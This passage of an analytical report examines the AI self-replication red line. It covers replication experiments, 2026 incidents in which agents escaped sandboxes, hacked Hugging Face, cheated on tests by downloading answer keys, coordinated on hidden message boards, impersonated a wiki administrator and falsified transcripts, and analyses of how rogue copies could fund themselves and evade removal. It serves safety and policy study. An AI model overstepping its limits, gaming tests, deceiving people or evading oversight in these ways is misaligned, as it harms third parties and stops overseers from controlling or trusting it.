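| Toronto worm, strong machines | A full copy | Yes | No |
| Toronto worm, weak machines | Controlling software without a model | Doubtful | No |
| Anthropic, GLM-5.2 | A much smaller model | Not directly | No |

If the red line forbids the ability to self-replicate, AI systems crossed it long ago, and the title of the Fudan researchers' first paper is correct. The researchers found from release dates that models may have been able to copy themselves as early as June 2024, three months after the Beijing meeting. So many people have downloaded these models that nobody could withdraw them.

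If the red line forbids only the act of copying without approval, none of the main results breaches it, because the researchers asked for every copy. An ordinary experiment can hardly breach it, since the people running it have agreed to whatever happens inside it. The upgrade scenario comes closest to an exception, because its researchers never explicitly approved a copy, though they designed the situation to find out whether the system would make one.

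The word "assistance" is also ambiguous. The Fudan researchers say that nobody intervened once a trial began, so on a strict reading their systems copied themselves unaided and broke the rule even though they had approval. A defender of the systems could argue that the researchers gave enough assistance by providing the machine, the key and the software for running commands. The Beijing scientists didn't say when assistance has to happen or how much of it is enough.

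The least obvious difficulty is that the agents in these tests installed models other than themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 installed a less capable Qwen model, and GLM-5.2 installed a far less capable model with eight billion weights. These copies are neither exact nor "of similar or greater abilities", so the two most widely reported results of 2026 fall outside the Beijing sentence. This isn't reassuring, because an agent that can install Qwen on a stranger's computer could probably install itself if it had its own weights and a large enough machine. GLM-5.2's weights are public, so that model would need only the machine.

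But the difference matters because an AI system that can spread only a much weaker model may produce descendants too weak to copy themselves. The smaller models in Anthropic's study made too many mistakes to do the whole job reliably, so a population of them might die out after a generation or two unless a stronger model kept helping. The Fudan researchers required an exact copy for this reason.

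The same question applies to the worm's software on weak machines. It finds and attacks targets like the rest of the worm, but it can't make decisions when it loses contact with a stronger machine. An engineer might count 20 copies on the network where a lawyer would count only those with a model, though the distinction makes no difference to somebody whose computer has been taken over.

Russell's version of the line avoids some of these problems by forbidding attempts, whether or not they succeed, because he holds that an attempt reveals "unacceptable intent". This works well for a system that tries to copy itself unprompted. In most of these tests, though, the researchers intended the copying, so an attempt showed only that the model had followed instructions.

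A graded scale might describe the results better than a single line does. *SOCK* (2025), a set of tests for self-replication, defines several levels of replication and of persistence, so a system can be further along in one than in the other. On that scale, Fudan's systems, the worm and GLM-5.2 would all have made different kinds of progress, and nobody would need to argue about whether they had replicated. But someone would still have to pick the level at which governments should act, and the replication line would lose the all-or-nothing simplicity that helped people agree on it.

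### Whether arguing about definitions replaces action

David Manheim, who works on AI risk and policy, has argued that disputes over definitions like these replace action. The history of the replication red line partly supports him. In December 2024, the Fudan researchers announced that two models had crossed it and called for international cooperation. People then debated whether copying within one machine counted, and no developer is known to have withdrawn a model over the finding. Palisade's results led to a similar debate about planted weaknesses, and Anthropic's to one about unlocked devices. Each objection was reasonable, but together they meant that no result was treated as requiring a response.

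The reply to Manheim is that red lines still help if someone enforces them. Most laws have unclear edges, but people obey them anyway because a court or an inspector will settle doubtful cases. Nobody has that role for the replication red line. Scientists wrote it, no government adopted it, and anyone who dislikes a result can propose a narrower definition without persuading a judge. On this view, the arguments about definitions result from the lack of enforcement, and a regulator with the power to decide would end most of them.

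The experiments support this reply in one respect, because they show that a workable definition exists. Fudan's definition is precise enough for any testing laboratory to use. It requires that the model and its controlling software be running on the target machine and that the copy answer a greeting. A regulator could require ten trials before a developer releases a model's weights, and forbid the release if even one succeeded. The regulator could also count installing a weaker model as replication, which would cover the results with Claude and GLM-5.2.

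Nobody has seriously proposed such a rule, less because it is vague than because it would have blocked too many useful models. It would have stopped the release of a model with 14 billion weights that runs on a good personal computer, and of many more useful models since. It would apply to Z.ai, which signed the Global Call and makes GLM-5.2, and to Meta and Alibaba, whose models were the first to pass Fudan's test. A looser rule could forbid only copies that, for example, survive for a month against active defenders or earn enough to cover their running costs. That rule would allow all of these models, but testing for such copies properly would mean releasing a self-spreading system among real defenders to see whether they could stop it.

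## Incidents and analyses of how copying could cause harm

In the experiments, models copied themselves because people had told them to or had built them to spread. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into real computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. These incidents came closer than any others to the loss of control that supporters of the red line fear, but none is known to have involved self-copying.

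### Two escapes without copies

In July, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test. The report describes them taking data and passwords but not copying their own weights.

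In August, the security firm Frontier Security reported that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had found an open internet connection during a test and downloaded the answer key. The firm was using test software from the UK's AI Security Institute, so some reports linked the incident to the institute. Kimi K3 did not copy itself, and The Next Web (2026) noted that it hadn't hacked anyone.

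A ban on the act of replicating would have covered neither case. A ban on the ability to replicate might have covered the first, since a model that can take over other companies' servers could plausibly install itself on one if it had access to its own weights. But the model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, so a rule requiring proof of safety before release would not have applied to it.

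The Beijing scientists' separate red line on cyberattacks fits the July intrusion better. But it applies to attacks that cause serious harm, and the agents obtained only a limited amount of private data.

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an AI model spreading itself outside a test. In October 2026, Anthropic still thought that small models might be months away from doing so on household devices, according to KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026). Yet since about mid-2024, anyone has been able to download a model that can copy itself in a laboratory. Perhaps nobody has seriously tried to release one, or the copies stopped running, or they are still running unnoticed.

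### The steps from a copy to a catastrophe

To cause a catastrophe by copying itself, a system would have to obtain its weights, find computers that can run them, pay for or seize those computers, avoid removal, and then do serious harm. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues designed RepliBench to test the first four steps, but not the last.

A system with an even chance at each of five steps would complete all five about 3 per cent of the time. If a hundred such systems tried independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 96 per cent. But real attempts are not independent. If no current model can hide from investigators, for example, every attempt will fail at that step. Repeated attempts therefore raise the chance of success only if the failures are due to bad luck rather than a lack of ability.

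Model weights are difficult to obtain at some companies, but anyone can download those of open-weight models. In May 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI required a second person to approve access to model weights, according to a video on research into AI agents inside the leading companies (Wiblin, 2026). Google DeepMind was planning a similar rule, and Meta, xAI and DeepSeek were not known to have one.

An AI system might not need to take its weights anywhere to cause harm. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* describes hackers who break into an AI company, fail to get the model out, and run an unauthorised copy on the company's own machines. They would get most of the benefits of a stolen model. A model acting on its own could do the same, and protections against theft wouldn't stop it because the weights would never leave the company's machines.

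The July agents showed that finding and seizing computers is no longer much of an obstacle, at least against some targets. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). But running commands on a server is easier than running a large model on it, and OpenAI doesn't mention in its account whether any of those servers could have run one.

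Paying for computers is much harder for current models. Wiblin describes a trial in which Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, four days and internet access, and was told to make as much money as possible. It made no money in any of its four runs. A system that seizes computers avoids this problem until the owners notice.

Avoiding removal also looks difficult, though how difficult depends on how closely anyone is looking. David Rein, a researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing its defences, found that models made obvious mistakes when they tried to hide. When given a list of strategies for evading the company's monitoring, the best models could hardly tell the good ones from the bad. He estimated that Anthropic would catch a misbehaving model within days, or weeks at most.

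OpenAI took longer. One of its teams noticed agents using the internet without permission in late May, but the people who later handled the problem didn't learn how significant this was. In early July, staff rebuilt an internal service that the agents had been using to exchange messages, and this happened to delete the messages. The agents had a new message board by 8 July, and a security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover what they were doing.

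The agents were not especially stealthy. OpenAI had not turned on its usual monitors for these tests, and it later concluded that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. A copy on a neglected machine could go unnoticed for much longer.

The last step, serious harm, is the least studied. Redwood Research argues that an AI system could cause a catastrophe only through a few wildly superhuman actions or a very large number of more ordinary ones. Copying helps mainly with the second, because more copies can do more work.

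### METR's changing assessment

In November 2024, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, published an analysis of "rogue replication", in which AI agents outside anyone's control earn money, acquire computing power and multiply. METR found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale if the agents were capable enough.

METR estimated that agents capturing 5 per cent of the market for one kind of email fraud against businesses would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The agents could use shell companies to get past identity checks, or buy gaming processors. They could also spread across many small, hidden groups of machines, making it hard for the authorities to shut them all down.

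METR's later work measured real agents rather than hypothetical, more capable ones. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR's researchers access to their best internal models. The researchers asked whether these models could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. A rogue deployment is also autonomous replication if it includes a new working copy of the model on other machines.

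The assessment quoted in Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* (2026) concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust. The quoted passage says the agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active company investigation, or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

The motive they found was to finish a task. Developers train models to complete tasks, and some models cheat when a task is very hard. An agent that runs out of computing power may look for more so that it can finish, without any wish to escape or survive. In Scientific American, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, made a similar point about the July intrusion. He thought "rogue" was a fair description of behaviour far beyond what OpenAI had intended, but not if it meant that the model had developed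 malicious goals.

The 2024 and 2026 analyses are compatible because they concern different agents in different places. An agent inside an AI company has processors available, but the company's security staff are watching it. An agent on the open internet would have to find its own processors, though often nobody would be looking for it. The 2026 finding therefore can't rule out a small population of agents surviving on badly maintained computers elsewhere.

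The evidence is also going out of date quickly. In June, METR (2026) expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and the intrusion came in July. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that skills useful for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

That month METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was about AI systems that automate research, not ones that copy themselves.

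### A population that nobody can remove

The case for taking replication seriously is that people might never be able to undo it. *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, a post written at CeSIA, one of the organisations behind the Global Call, describes how a system could fund its own copying. If renting a processor costs $1 an hour and the system can reliably earn more than that, it can pay for itself and save towards another copy, which can do the same.

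The post compares such a population to an endemic virus. Even if every large cloud company restarted its machines, a copy could survive on a home computer, or a person could download the model and start it again. Shutting down the internet might not be enough either, and would cut off food supplies to cities. Over time, the copies best at surviving and hiding would become more common. The post gives a personal estimate of 60 per cent for the chance that fully adaptive replication leads to an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control.

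Whether a population of AI copies lasts depends on how many new copies each one makes, on average, before someone removes it. Suppose each makes a new copy every ten days. If defenders remove a typical copy after seven days, the average is 0.7, and a population of 1,000 falls to about 28 in ten generations. If a typical copy lasts 14 days, the average is 1.4, and the same population grows to almost 29,000. These figures are invented, and real growth would slow as the copies ran out of suitable machines. But defenders don't have to find every copy at once, as long as they remove copies faster than new ones replace them.

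One surviving copy is therefore less dangerous than the post suggests. If defenders have fixed the weaknesses that let the first population spread, a survivor that repeats the same methods will probably fail. To spread again, it has to find new weaknesses faster than people fix them, so adaptation matters more than copying. The post largely accepts this, since it expects early versions to be "very dumb" and stoppable if they cause enough disruption.

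The July intrusion illustrates why replication would still matter. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it could stop the test runs and quarantine the weights of the model mainly responsible, because everything was running on machines it controlled. It could not have done the same to a working copy on somebody else's servers. On this view, harm can begin before a model replicates, but replication may leave the developer unable to end it.

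### Harm without copying

The same intrusion is also the best evidence that copying is a poor marker of danger. The agents didn't need to copy themselves because OpenAI had already started tens of thousands of agents for its tests. About 1,200 of them found the message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR and a researcher from Redwood Research.

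These agents were supposed to work separately, but they shared discoveries, divided the work and achieved things none could have done alone. The agent that started the board passed its research to a newer one, which then organised hundreds of others. The project could therefore outlast the agents that began it, even though no weights moved. A ban on unapproved copying does not cover this danger, because every agent involved was an approved copy.

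The investigation still leaves open the possibility that the number of agents matters. If 700 agents could do what one couldn't, a system that copied itself without permission might become more dangerous by doing so. The red line would cover that system, but not a company that chose to run that many agents itself.

A second case from July also didn't depend on copying. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes tests in which some agents took action against real people and organisations. The agents had internet access, and some safety filters were switched off. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes the institute's count of 19 such instances in 122 runs of two tests. The agents' actions failed, and the institute knew of no real harm. Some agents invented human identities to deceive people, which a single agent can do without copying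 itself.

Copying isn't always dangerous when it does happen. If a model can't hide, all its copies will make the same mistake, and one investigator who understands that mistake may be able to find them all. Copies that depend on a more capable model running elsewhere are weaker still, because shutting down that model stops the spread if it can't also move. Critics of Anthropic's experiments with household devices objected that the controlling model had run elsewhere, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026).

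A population of capable copies might also survive without posing much of a threat. Governments and manufacturers could keep it from getting most new processors, so it would fall further behind AI systems with legitimate owners. Rohlf (2024), in *AI Replication*, complained that writers who predict catastrophe from replication rarely consider its economics or what limited earlier self-spreading software.

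Defenders can use capable models too. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company detected and analysed the July attack largely with AI. The Straits Times reported that one of the models it used was Z.ai's GLM-5.2, because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. In Anthropic's experiment three months later, GLM-5.2 spread another model across simulated household devices. A strict ban on models that can replicate might therefore have deprived Hugging Face of a tool it used to investigate the attack.

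On the present evidence, the red line on replication is a sensible way to prevent an incident that nobody can end, but a poor way to detect danger early. The agents of 2026 did their damage well before anyone reported one copying itself, so a developer that watched only for replication would have missed all of it.

### What would favour each view

The clearest evidence for replication as a marker would be a population of AI copies that survived a serious attempt to remove it. For example, the number of copies might keep growing while security companies and the police spent a month deleting them, or the copies might begin to pay for their own computers. If later generations also hid better than earlier ones, the worry about selection would look much stronger. These observations would matter far more than another high success rate on a prepared network.

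The opposite view would gain support if copies appeared outside a test and ordinary security updates removed them within days. A disaster caused by agents that never left their developer's machines would support it even more. The Hugging Face intrusion is already some evidence for it, but the harm was too limited to settle the argument.

Another year without a confirmed case of replication would be hard to interpret. It might mean that replication is less attractive or more difficult than people feared, but it would be weak evidence about what a more capable model could do. The first population of copies able to maintain itself might also be the first that nobody could remove, so waiting for the clearest evidence could mean waiting until it was too late to act.

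### What incident records miss

The public record is a poor guide to how often such incidents happen, because it includes only those that someone noticed and chose to disclose. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 cases in which leading companies' agents did something their users didn't want, escaped from a test or made up results.

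AI companies have often disclosed incidents after somebody else discovered them. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, as Axios reported. In September it emerged that OpenAI agents had taken over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages and had imitated one of its administrators. OpenAI seems to have known about this for months without disclosing it, according to Moody (2026) in the technology site Techdirt.

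Even a published investigation can miss a lot. OpenAI chose the dates that METR and Redwood Research could examine, which excluded the earlier incidents in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they had to rely for much of the reading on AI agents, which they considered often unreliable. Some activity was missing from their data. They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they checked, though on a small scale.

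Outside investigators also depend on the companies' cooperation. Any of the four developers in METR's assessment could have withdrawn without the public knowing. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had the right to block a later review, though it neither did so nor removed anything. METR also admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its decisions about what to publish.

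The record also contains more ordinary errors. *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (OECD, 2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, places the Kimi K3 test in the UK, apparently because the test software came from there. Chris Painter stressed at a US Senate hearing in September that policymakers need reliable information about what AI systems have actually done (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026). METR, which Painter leads, wants companies to track incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones.

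Better tracking of this kind would still be more likely to catch conspicuous incidents. The July agents drew attention because they overloaded a service, used stolen passwords and attacked a company with its own security team. An open-weight model that rented a server, paid the bill and attacked nobody would not draw attention in any of these ways. The cloud company would see an ordinary customer, and the model's developer would have no way of knowing the copy existed.
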